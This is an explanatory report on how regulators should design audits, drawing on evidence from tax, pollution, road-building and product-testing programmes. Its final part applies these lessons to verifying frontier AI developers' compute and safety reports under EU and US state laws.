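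The size of the adjustment remains uncertain. An earlier version, by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), estimated that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their income, including 6 percentage points of undetected sophisticated evasion. In the 2025 benchmark, offshore and pass-through evasion add 4.7 points, bringing the rate to 17.1%. The DCE row is especially uncertain because DCE estimates the total missing income but not how it is distributed across income groups. Different assumptions about that distribution change the rate for the top 0.1% by about 10 points.

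Later evidence supports some of the benchmark. Starting in 2014, a new law required foreign banks to report Americans' accounts. Researchers used these reports to estimate that the top 0.01% owned 33% of the wealth that individuals and partnerships held in tax havens, close to the benchmark's 36%. There is no similar check on the pass-through figures. The IRS last audited a random sample of partnerships in 1982, and it is often unclear whether a complicated partnership arrangement is illegal or merely aggressive.

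Economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimate that the top 1% account for about 18% of unreported income each year, compared with between 21.9% and 39.4% in Guyton and colleagues' estimates with DCE. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, point out that about two-thirds of the underreporting in Auten and Splinter's estimates never appeared in the random audits, so the result depends on how they divided this undetected underreporting among income groups. Reck also worked on the higher estimates, so the comment isn't independent, but the same objection applies to his own team's figures, as the range in the table shows.

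The dispute matters less for estimates of overall inequality. Across all the assumptions Guyton and colleagues tried with DCE, the top 1% received between 20.3% and 22.4% of the nation's taxable market income.

Random audits can, in principle, find sophisticated evasion. Reck, Risch and Zucman, in a reply to Auten and Splinter, criticized only the IRS's random audits "as they exist currently". Examiners with bank records and time to examine a business's books could have found much more in the same random sample.

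But evaders can adapt too. Guyton and colleagues model concealment as a fixed cost, such as the fee for setting up a shell company, which is worth paying to hide $5 million but not $5,000. The rich also face more audits, so they have more reason to choose methods an ordinary audit won't uncover. Auditors can therefore be least likely to detect the errors that matter most.

### Auditors with a reason not to look

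Tax examiners missed offshore accounts because they lacked the information to find them, but some auditors have a reason not to look for errors. For example, if the solvent firms chose and paid their own auditors, an auditor who failed too many reports could expect to lose clients to a more lenient rival.

An auditor who passes every report has a detection rate of zero and no false findings, so d − f is zero and the detection-rate formula has no answer. The same is true of an auditor who fails correct and incorrect reports equally often. Neither auditor's verdicts contain any information about the error rate, however many reports they audit.

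In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a conflict of interest in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true emissions were typically higher.

An outlier trigger would have missed these reports because the pattern appears only across many plants. If far more readings fall just below a limit than just above it, either plants are controlling their emissions very precisely or someone is adjusting the numbers, and only an independent measurement can show which.

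In a two-year field experiment, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a treatment group of plants, instead of letting the plants pick their own, and paid the auditors from a central pool. Back-checks repeated some of the measurements to test the auditors' work. Other plants stayed under the old system for comparison.

The auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully, and the share of plants that they falsely reported as meeting the pollution standards fell sharply. The treatment plants also reduced their pollution, which is important because better reporting need not change what a factory does. A plausible explanation is that a false pass had been cheaper than cleaning up, and the new system removed that option.

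Because the treatment plants got all the changes together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, central payment means the auditor doesn't depend on the plant for the fee, and back-checks make a false reading more likely to be caught. Any one of these might have produced most of the improvement, or they might work only in combination. Back-checks might do little, for example, if a dishonest auditor could still count on the plants for future work. To find out, researchers would have to test different parts of the reform on different groups of plants. Until then, a regulator that adopts only the cheapest part can't assume it will get the same results.

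Back-checks also help the regulator estimate total pollution. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading can differ from a later one at the same plant, but these differences should largely cancel out across many plants. If the repeat readings are consistently higher, the regulator can estimate how far the auditors understate pollution and correct the total. As with any retest, this works only if the regulator chose the plants at random and kept the choice secret.

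## How should audit rates, triggers, notice and penalties be set?

The Gujarat plants polluted less once they could no longer rely on auditors to pass them falsely. Filers react to audits, so an agency's choice of audit rate, trigger or fine also affects how many reports will be wrong.

### When does misreporting pay?

A firm that cares only about money will misreport if it gains more than it expects to lose. Let a be the probability of an audit, d the detection rate, F the penalty and g the gain from misreporting. Audits deter the firm if

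a × d × F > g

Here F covers everything the firm loses when an auditor catches it, including any gain it has to pay back.

Suppose solvent firms pay a fee of $500 per tonne, so firm C saved $20,000 by leaving 40 tonnes out of its report. If the agency audits 14.5% of firms and its inspectors find 60% of errors, firm C has an 8.7% chance of being caught, and only a penalty above $230,000 would deter it. If the law caps the penalty at $100,000, the agency has to audit more firms or find more of the errors. The table shows the audit rate the agency would need.

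| Gain from misreporting | Audit rate needed, 60% detection | Audit rate needed, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| $20,000 | 33% | 22% |
| $50,000 | 83% | 56% |
| $80,000 | Impossible | 89% |
| $95,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

If audits detect 60% of misreporting, a firm that is certain to be audited expects to lose only $60,000, so no audit rate can deter a firm that saves $80,000 by misreporting. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by setting the fine as a multiple of the gain. With an 8.7% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least 11.5 times the gain.

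The chance of being caught grows with the number of lies. If the agency draws a new sample every year, it has about a 37% chance of catching a firm that lies five years in a row. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) found the same chance of exposing a country that hid five nuclear warheads among Starlink's 7,852 satellites, if inspectors checked a random tenth of the satellites.

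GAO's lobbying audits do not come close to meeting the condition. With a 1 in 700 chance of selection, the expected penalty would be about $280 even if GAO found every violation and courts always imposed the maximum $200,000. Yet most lobbyists can document most of what they report, so something else must keep them honest, such as conscience, reputation or an overestimate of the risk. The formula omits these factors, and filers seldom know a or d.

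### Two experiments on audits and honesty

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how Danish taxpayers respond to audits, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, threatening either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one.

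The first year's audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks also reported to the agency, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to report more of the second kind, and the effect of a letter was larger when it said an audit was certain. Neither audits nor letters changed what people reported when the agency had a second source, because someone whose employer reports her wages can't hide them, whatever the audit rate. The solvent agency might therefore gain more from requiring suppliers to report their deliveries than from doubling its audits.

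*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested a much larger change in audit probability in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with public money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development auditors. In 283 villages chosen by lottery, residents learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, and he compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Because some sand always blows away, he built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without theft.

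In villages without the guaranteed audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058), and in one version of the analysis it was only 4.8 points. When smaller structures such as culverts were included, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than anything the auditors did on site.

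Villages were certain to be audited, yet 19.2% still went missing, which suggests that the detection rate, the penalty or both were low. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. This penalty seems to have mattered most to village heads who faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that the certainty of an audit reduced the missing share in their villages to about 6%.

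The audits may also have shifted some corruption into hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in villages with a guaranteed audit. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with nepotism, though they may have trusted their relatives to do good work.

Audits may also weaken other checks. Olken found that inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little average effect on the missing share. But *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that the invitations greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was planned and had no effect where one was. If villagers monitor officials less because they expect an audit, an agency should count that loss against the benefit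 of its audits.

### Why a known cutoff invites false reports

If firms that use solvent learn that the agency audits every report below 7 tonnes per 1,000 units and no others, a firm that used 12 tonnes can report 7.1 without risk. If the agency also audits a random 10% of reports above the cutoff, that firm faces an expected fine of $6,000, assuming 60% detection and a $100,000 fine. This won't deter a firm that saves $20,000 by underreporting, so the agency should also raise the audit probability gradually as reported use falls toward the cutoff, instead of jumping from 10% to 100% at 7 tonnes.

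Economists disagree about whether to audit only reports below a cutoff, but two papers support doing so under certain conditions. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studied a lender who has to pay to check a borrower's earnings. If each report either always or never leads to a check, the lender should check only when the borrower reports earning too little to repay the debt. *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) found that when taxes and fines are fixed sums, auditing everyone who reports an income below a cutoff works at least as well as auditing taxpayers at random, all with the same probability.

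Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, concluded that audits should be random if filers dislike risk, and that the agency should reward people whom it audits and finds honest. Auditing every filer with a heavy penalty deters more than it needs to, so the agency can save money by lowering the probability of an audit until cheating is barely unprofitable. Their result differs from Townsend's largely because the models allow different rules, and Townsend himself noted that random checks could work better than fixed ones. In practice, random audits also still work when everyone knows about them, whereas a fixed cutoff has to stay secret.

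All three models assume that the agency will carry out the audits it announces. *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) drops this assumption and lets the agency decide whom to audit after seeing the returns. In this model, the agency audits people less often the more income they report, and some underreporting always remains.

A simple inspection game shows why. Suppose an audit costs the agency $5,000, and the agency values each error it finds at $100,000 in avoided harm. If audits catch 60% of errors, an audit is worth its cost only when at least 8.3% of reports are wrong. If every firm is honest, the agency stops auditing and firms start to cheat, but if it audits every firm, they stop cheating and the audits are no longer worth their cost. The only stable outcome is that 8.3% of firms cheat and the agency audits 33% of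 all firms, the rate at which the expected penalty equals the $20,000 a firm saves by cheating.

Doubling the fine to $200,000 wouldn't reduce cheating in this game. The agency would need to audit only 17% of firms to make cheating unprofitable, so it would halve its audits, and 8.3% of firms would still cheat. But if a law required it to audit 35% of firms at the original fine, no firm would gain by cheating. The agency would then find almost no cheating, so someone would probably propose abolishing the audits.

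### A deterrent changes the error rate

Filers may have a low error rate because they are honest, or only because they are being audited. Random audits estimate the error rate under the current rules, but they can't show what it would be without audits.

Telling firms before they file that they will be audited biases even the estimate of current errors. In Indonesian villages that expected an audit of their road projects, 19.2% of spending was missing, compared with 27.7% in the others, so an estimate based only on the villages expecting audits would have been too low for the rest. If the agency draws its sample after everyone has filed, the audited and unaudited firms will have written their reports under the same threat of audit.

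To measure deterrence, the agency needs to compare groups that expect different chances of an audit. It could tell a random 100 solvent firms before they file that half of them will be audited, leave another random 100 at the usual rate, and then audit a sample from each group equally thoroughly. If 2% of reports in the first group and 6% in the second were wrong, the difference would roughly estimate how much the extra threat of an audit reduced errors, though the samples are too small for a precise figure. The agency should leave the first group out of its estimate for the whole industry or weight it separately.

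### Three schemes that mix random and targeted selection

ENERGY STAR is the US government's label for energy-saving products. Private certification bodies approve each model and later test a sample of them. Under ENERGY STAR's requirements, updated in January 2026, each body must test at least 10% of its models every year in most categories, such as dishwashers, and 5% in others, such as televisions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certification body must choose the rest at random.

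A certification body with 200 dishwasher models would test 20, at least ten of them at random. If all ten passed, up to about a quarter of the models that EPA hadn't nominated could still be faulty. EPA could get a much better estimate by combining the random tests from all the certification bodies, weighted by their sampling rates. A rule in EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Supplement* (2022) complicates this by letting a manufacturer have a model excused if a certification body obtained the same model, or one from the same family, for testing the year before. Manufacturers know that such a model's chance of selection can fall to zero for a year.

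EPA also checks the fuel economy of new cars. Carmakers test their own vehicles, and EPA repeats the tests on roughly 15% to 20% of models, according to the government's consumer guide to fuel economy. The rules let EPA choose the models, and it selects some at random and targets others. If EPA doesn't repeat a test, the carmaker must sometimes do so, for instance when the result is better than expected, when the car may have the best fuel economy in its class, or when the figure is close to the threshold for the "gas guzzler" tax on inefficient cars. The last trigger helps because a known threshold gives carmakers a reason to report figures that just avoid the tax.

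The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed US companies. Each year it visits every firm with more than 100 such clients, and it visits the others at least every three years. At each firm it reviews a selection of audits, most chosen for risk and some at random.

| Scheme | Selection | What the public sees | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENERGY STAR | Up to half nominated by EPA, the rest random | Names of disqualified models | An estimate for each category, if EPA pools and weights the random tests |
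| Fuel economy | Chosen by EPA, with no fixed split in the rules | The official mileage of each model | Corrections to the tested models |
| PCAOB | Mostly by risk, some random | Faults in each firm's audits, without the clients' names | Findings on the reviewed audits, which the PCAOB warns against projecting to the firm's other work |

### Selecting reports and notifying filers

An agency that has never measured its error rate should start by choosing at least half of its audits at random. In the solvent example, 40% of flagged reports were wrong but only 3.2% of unflagged ones, so moving ten audits from flagged reports to the random sample means finding almost four fewer errors. After a few years, the agency will know more about how well its trigger identifies wrong reports and could reduce the random share, though never to zero.

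The agency should tell filers that it may audit any report and which data it compares, but keep its cutoffs and weights secret so that firms can't tailor their reports to avoid triggering an audit. This secrecy also prevents filers from checking whether the trigger is unfair to them, so an independent body with access to the formula should review it. Former staff may eventually reveal the cutoff, so the agency should change it from time to time, before it sees that year's reports.

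Firms should know the overall audit rate in advance, but none should learn that it has been selected until it has filed. After that, the agency should give only as much notice as it needs to get access to the firm's staff and records. An inspector who arrives unannounced may waste a day because the bookkeeper is away, while a month's notice gives a dishonest firm time to fake invoices.

ENERGY STAR avoids most of this problem by having certification bodies buy test units from shops where they can, so a company can't easily send a specially prepared dishwasher. This costs more, and EPA allows exceptions for products that are very expensive or made to order, such as large commercial ovens. For these products, the certification body can take a unit from the production line, and the manufacturer may run the test in its own laboratory while the certification body watches.

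### How deep should an audit go?

Deterrence depends on the audit rate times the detection rate. If inspectors spend twice as long on each audit, they can do only half as many, so this improves deterrence only if it more than doubles the detection rate. But where the law caps the fine, deeper audits may be the only way to deter the firms that gain most from misreporting.

A sensible compromise is to give every selected report a basic check, then thoroughly audit a random subset of them and any report that fails the check. The thorough audits also show how many errors the basic check misses. The drawbacks are that the agency can do fewer audits overall, and that a firm that passes a basic check may wrongly assume the agency has approved everything. The US Department of Energy's slides on its *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Program* (2021) describe a similar sequence, in which products go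 on to a second stage of testing only if the first result warrants it. The agency also has to say beforehand what counts as failing. For the ENERGY STAR label, a separate directive, EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024), covers sample sizes and how to determine a failure.

Auditors also have to collect evidence that would support a penalty. The Indonesian auditors gave worse administrative scores to villages where more money was missing, so they evidently noticed signs of a problem, but a sign such as a missing receipt doesn't prove theft.

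### Refusals, appeals and corrections

The penalty for refusing an audit should be at least as large as the penalty for failing one. Otherwise, a firm that underreported its solvent use would refuse the audit. This rule can punish honest firms that have good reasons for refusing, such as a fire that destroyed their records, so the agency needs a way to grant exceptions.

Manufacturers could avoid ENERGY STAR's tests by claiming that a selected model is no longer on sale. In that case, EPA has the model removed from the list of certified products, unless another model in the same family is available to test. The company must then reconfirm that all its other certified models are available, and the certification body picks another of the company's models to test. The certification body must also give EPA a list twice a year of the models it selected but didn't test, with the reasons.

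Firms need a way to appeal because even accurate auditors will fail some correct reports. Suppose an agency audits 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong. If auditors detect 60% of the wrong reports and wrongly fail 1% of the correct ones, they will find 30 wrong reports and accuse about ten honest firms, nearly a quarter of all the firms that fail. The agency should allow an appeal to someone other than the original auditor before it imposes a penalty or names the firm. According to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*, companies can dispute a failed test before they lose the label. The agency should set a short deadline for appeals, because a faulty product stays on sale during an appeal and large companies can afford better lawyers. The number of successful appeals also gives the agency a rough idea of how often its auditors make false findings.

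The agency should let firms correct their reports without penalty, but only until it announces which firms it will audit. If the offer stays open longer, a dishonest firm can wait to see whether it is selected before correcting its report, so F falls to almost nothing. Lobbyists often have this option. They have 60 days to fix a defective filing after congressional officials notify them, and GAO's contact prompted nearly a quarter of the lobbyists in its 2025 audit report to amend their filings. However, a firm that discovers an honest mistake after an early deadline may keep quiet. The agency could reduce the fine for such firms without waiving it.

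### What should the agency publish?

The agency should publish its estimated error rate, with the margin of error, and the numbers of random audits, targeted audits and refusals. It should report the random and targeted results separately, so that nobody mistakes the failure rate among suspicious reports for the rate across the whole industry. Publishing separate results reveals a little about how well the trigger works, which may help firms evade it, but it doesn't reveal the cutoff.

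Publicly naming firms that fail an audit adds a penalty that isn't limited by legal caps on fines. The Indonesian village heads cared about the next election, and a manufacturer may care more about its customers than about a fine. ENERGY STAR, for example, lists disqualified products on its website. But a firm could lose more business than a small error warrants, so the agency should name firms only after any appeal is decided and say how serious the error was.

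Naming the firms that pass can also cause problems. DOE decided not to release results for products that met the ENERGY STAR requirements or missed them by no more than 5%. In earlier tests of compact fluorescent lamps, publishing such results had given the lamps that passed an unfair market advantage, presumably over untested lamps. DOE could still have published how many products passed without naming them.

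By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, and publishes them if it doesn't. This gives firms a strong reason to cooperate, but the public may spend a year relying on auditors whose weaknesses the regulator already knows about.

### Limits set by budgets and politics

An agency can lose the staff it needs to run even a well-designed audit program. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) reports that the IRS workforce shrank 25% in the six months to September 2025. Examinations and collections lost about 36% of their staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, according to CFO Brew. The IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts*, and its small-business division paused new audits from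 March until the fiscal year ended in September. Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* reports that audits of partnerships fell 76% between 2023 and 2025. Random audits of partnerships' owners had rarely examined the partnerships themselves properly.

Revenue from tax audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year. The additional tax that auditors proposed fell from $31.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $26.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy. These figures don't include any loss of deterrence, which may take years to appear because people first have to notice that audits are rarer. If the chance of an audit falls by 30%, penalties have to rise by 43% to deter as much as before.

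Michigan Public reports that the head of the IRS told lawmakers technology was helping the agency target its audits more efficiently. Better targeting could make up for some of the lost audits, but the IRS needs random audits to keep its risk scores accurate. Random audits are vulnerable to cuts because they bring in less money than targeted audits and their benefits come later. Lawmakers can protect them by requiring a minimum number, much as they require GAO to audit lobbyists every year, but this gives the agency less freedom to move staff in an emergency.

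Lawmakers can also abolish random audits. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign-finance law, audited randomly selected congressional campaigns in the 1970s. In 1979 Congress, whose members' own campaigns could be selected, ended the commission's authority to do this. The commission now has to review a campaign committee's reports first, and it can generally open an audit only if they fall short of its standards for "substantial compliance". Committees that accept public money for a presidential campaign still face mandatory audits. But a congressional campaign that files false reports has little reason to expect an audit if the reports are neat and consistent, and the commission has no random sample from which to estimate how many campaigns do this.

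## What do AI developers report, and how many of them are there?

The agencies described so far choose from hundreds, thousands or millions of reports. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a regulator checking their reports has very few filers to sample.

Developers may have to report their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers use this figure to decide whom to regulate, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and developers can estimate the figure before training starts. Developers also publish safety reports, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

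### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two reporting duties. A developer must notify the Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and provide it on request. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

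The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under its guidelines (European Commission, 2025), it can demand information, test models itself, order a developer to fix or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving misleading answers to a request for information is one of the grounds for a fine. The Commission also warns developers that don't follow an approved code of practice to expect more requests, which is a crude form of targeted selection.

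The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A framework sets out how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report accompanies each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the basic contents of a New York transparency report, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

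These items don't include the model's training compute. The state laws use compute to decide who must report, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but don't require developers to publish it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed much fuller reports in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would tell governments about the design and compute of current and upcoming training runs, and would disclose near misses.

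Developers must report serious incidents too. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further than the other two. Each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. A large developer is one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. When Illinois passed its law, neither California nor New York required independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. (California's governor has since signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on outside checks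 of AI.)

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The auditor doesn't have to count wrong statements, so even a full set of these audits would not produce an error rate unless the regulator set a rule for counting them.

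The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The ban doesn't cover statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an auditor could count errors that the state couldn't punish.

From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement with the state's emergency management agency that names their owners and contacts. The agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Auditors can use this list as a sampling frame, but it will omit developers that fail to file. The agency can charge them $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford. New York has a similar requirement, and its filings go to the state's Department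 of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who receives reports | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission | Not required |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The public; Department of Financial Services | Not required |
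| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The public; emergency management agency and attorney general | From 2028 |

At the federal level, developers have made only voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

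None of the four laws appears to require the regulator to choose any reports at random for checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that neither an earlier US executive order nor the draft AI Act had developed robust spot-checking, by which it means randomised inspections. But the Commission's power to demand documents is broad enough for it to choose some models at random.

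### Two ways to estimate training compute

No meter on a data centre shows a model's training compute, so the developer has to calculate it. The Commission's guidelines describe two common methods. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40% of it, the training compute is about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

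The second method counts operations from the model's design. For some large language models of the "dense" kind, which use the whole model for every piece of text, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the hardware figure.

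Each method depends on numbers that outsiders rarely know. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%. An auditor who knew the number of chips and the training time in this example, but not the utilisation, could only say that the compute was between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 7.5 × 10²⁵. The design method requires the size of the model and its training data, which developers often consider more secret than their hardware records. It must also count only the parameters that the model uses for each token. If the model uses a tenth of them, counting them all makes the estimate ten times too high.

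The simple formula can be accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods give similar results when all the inputs are available, but can differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess some of them.

Deciding which operations to count is a bigger problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments, and training a larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate. Training the parent model may account for most of the compute behind the new model's abilities.

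Experts can reach very different compute totals from the same facts. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. The Commission's rule for combined models gives a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10²⁵ FLOP, though they acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule applied to the developer before calling its figure wrong.

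### What would count as an error?

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". An estimate of 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within the margin if the true figure is between 7 × 10²⁴ and 13 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, a developer can overstate the true figure by more than it can understate it. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could report anything from 7.7 × 10²⁴ (23% too low) to 1.43 × 10²⁵ (43% too high). A model that took 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold for systemic risk, but a report of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would be within the margin and below the threshold.

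An auditor should therefore record separately whether the figure is within 30% and whether the developer put the model on the right side of the threshold. The second result matters more to the public because it determines whether the developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks.

A developer's "best judgement" of its compute can be honest and still wrong by more than 30%, because the developer may make the estimate before training ends. The guidelines expect developers to write down their assumptions and methods, which lets an auditor check whether the estimate was right and whether the developer had good grounds for it. If the developer kept no such notes, the figure is unsupported, even if it is correct.

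The 30% margin is of little use if the auditor's own estimate is much less precise. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for estimates by both methods and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, which would catch only very large errors. A developer that reported half the compute it used would be far outside the Commission's margin, but an auditor working from guessed inputs could mistake the gap for an ordinary difference between methods. To enforce a 30% margin, the auditor needs the developer's own logs or measurements from the chips and the computing jobs they ran.

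No such number exists for safety reports. A developer might write that it tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge and found that the model gave little help. The auditor can check whether the tests took place and whether the report gives the right scores, but "little help" is a judgement on which competent auditors may disagree. A regulator that wants an error rate should tell auditors in advance which statements count as factual claims and how to record the rest.

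### Ten filers are too few to sample

The number of developers the US laws cover will become clearer once developers have filed with the states. Six companies signed the White House accord, so ten is a reasonable round number for an example.

Suppose one of ten developers files a false report. If a regulator audits three of the ten at random, it has a 30% chance of choosing the false report. If its auditors find 60% of the errors in the reports they examine, its chance of catching the developer falls to 18%. Even nine audits would leave a 10% chance of not choosing the false report.

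The regulator also learns little about the other seven developers from three clean audits. If five of the ten reports were false, it would still have an 8.3% chance of drawing three true ones. Using the same test that the solvent agency applied to its 100 clean audits, the regulator could rule out six or more false reports but not five.

The regulator should therefore audit all ten. Ten audits a year is not many, though each would be a much bigger job than a visit to a solvent firm. A developer that knows it will be audited also has more reason to be honest. Auditing everyone removes sampling error, so the regulator has to worry only about what its auditors miss. Illinois has in effect chosen this approach by requiring an audit of every large developer.

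An outlier trigger also works badly with ten filers, because the regulator would have to estimate what is normal from the same ten reports. If the figures followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could easily be 30% smaller or 80% larger than the regulator's estimate. A common rule flags any figure more than three standard deviations from the average, but with ten reports it can never flag anything. An extreme figure raises the standard deviation it is measured against, so no figure can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average of the ten.

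AI developers' reports also differ from each other for honest reasons. The compute used for the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a model trained six months after its rivals could have used about twice as much. The regulator would learn more by comparing each report with other evidence about the same model, such as its energy use or performance, than by comparing it with other developers' reports.

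### Sampling something smaller than a developer

Even if a regulator audits every developer, it can't verify every line of a long safety report or inspect every chip in a large data centre. It can still choose at random what to check within each developer, but its sampling unit then has to be something more numerous than developers, such as lines of a report or chips.

| Unit | How many there might be | Where the list would come from |
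|---|---|---|
| Developer | About ten | State filings |
| Model | Dozens or more | Public releases and notifications to the Commission |
| Training run | Several for each model | Developers' own logs |
| Chip | 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B | Owners' inventories and sales records |
| Workload (computing job) | Thousands or more | Data-centre operators' records |
| Statement | Perhaps 50 per report | The report itself |

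Only some of these lists are independent of the developer. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of its own logs, so a sample from those logs would never include it. A cloud company's billing records would be harder to falsify, unless the cloud company and the developer are the same firm. The list of statements is the easiest to make because anyone can read the report, and the Illinois act makes this easier by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. However, a list of statements doesn't include anything the developer left out of the report.

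The number of units can also be hard to predict. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their lowest estimate was 25 models and their highest was 2,007. A regulator planning to audit 10% of models could have needed between 3 and 201 audits.

Changing the unit also changes what the error rate means. If 2% of all statements are wrong, the errors could all be in one developer's report or spread evenly among ten. If 1% of chips were doing undeclared work, that could be harmless maintenance on a small cluster or a hidden training run on a very large one. The regulator should publish how errors are distributed among developers as well as the overall rate.

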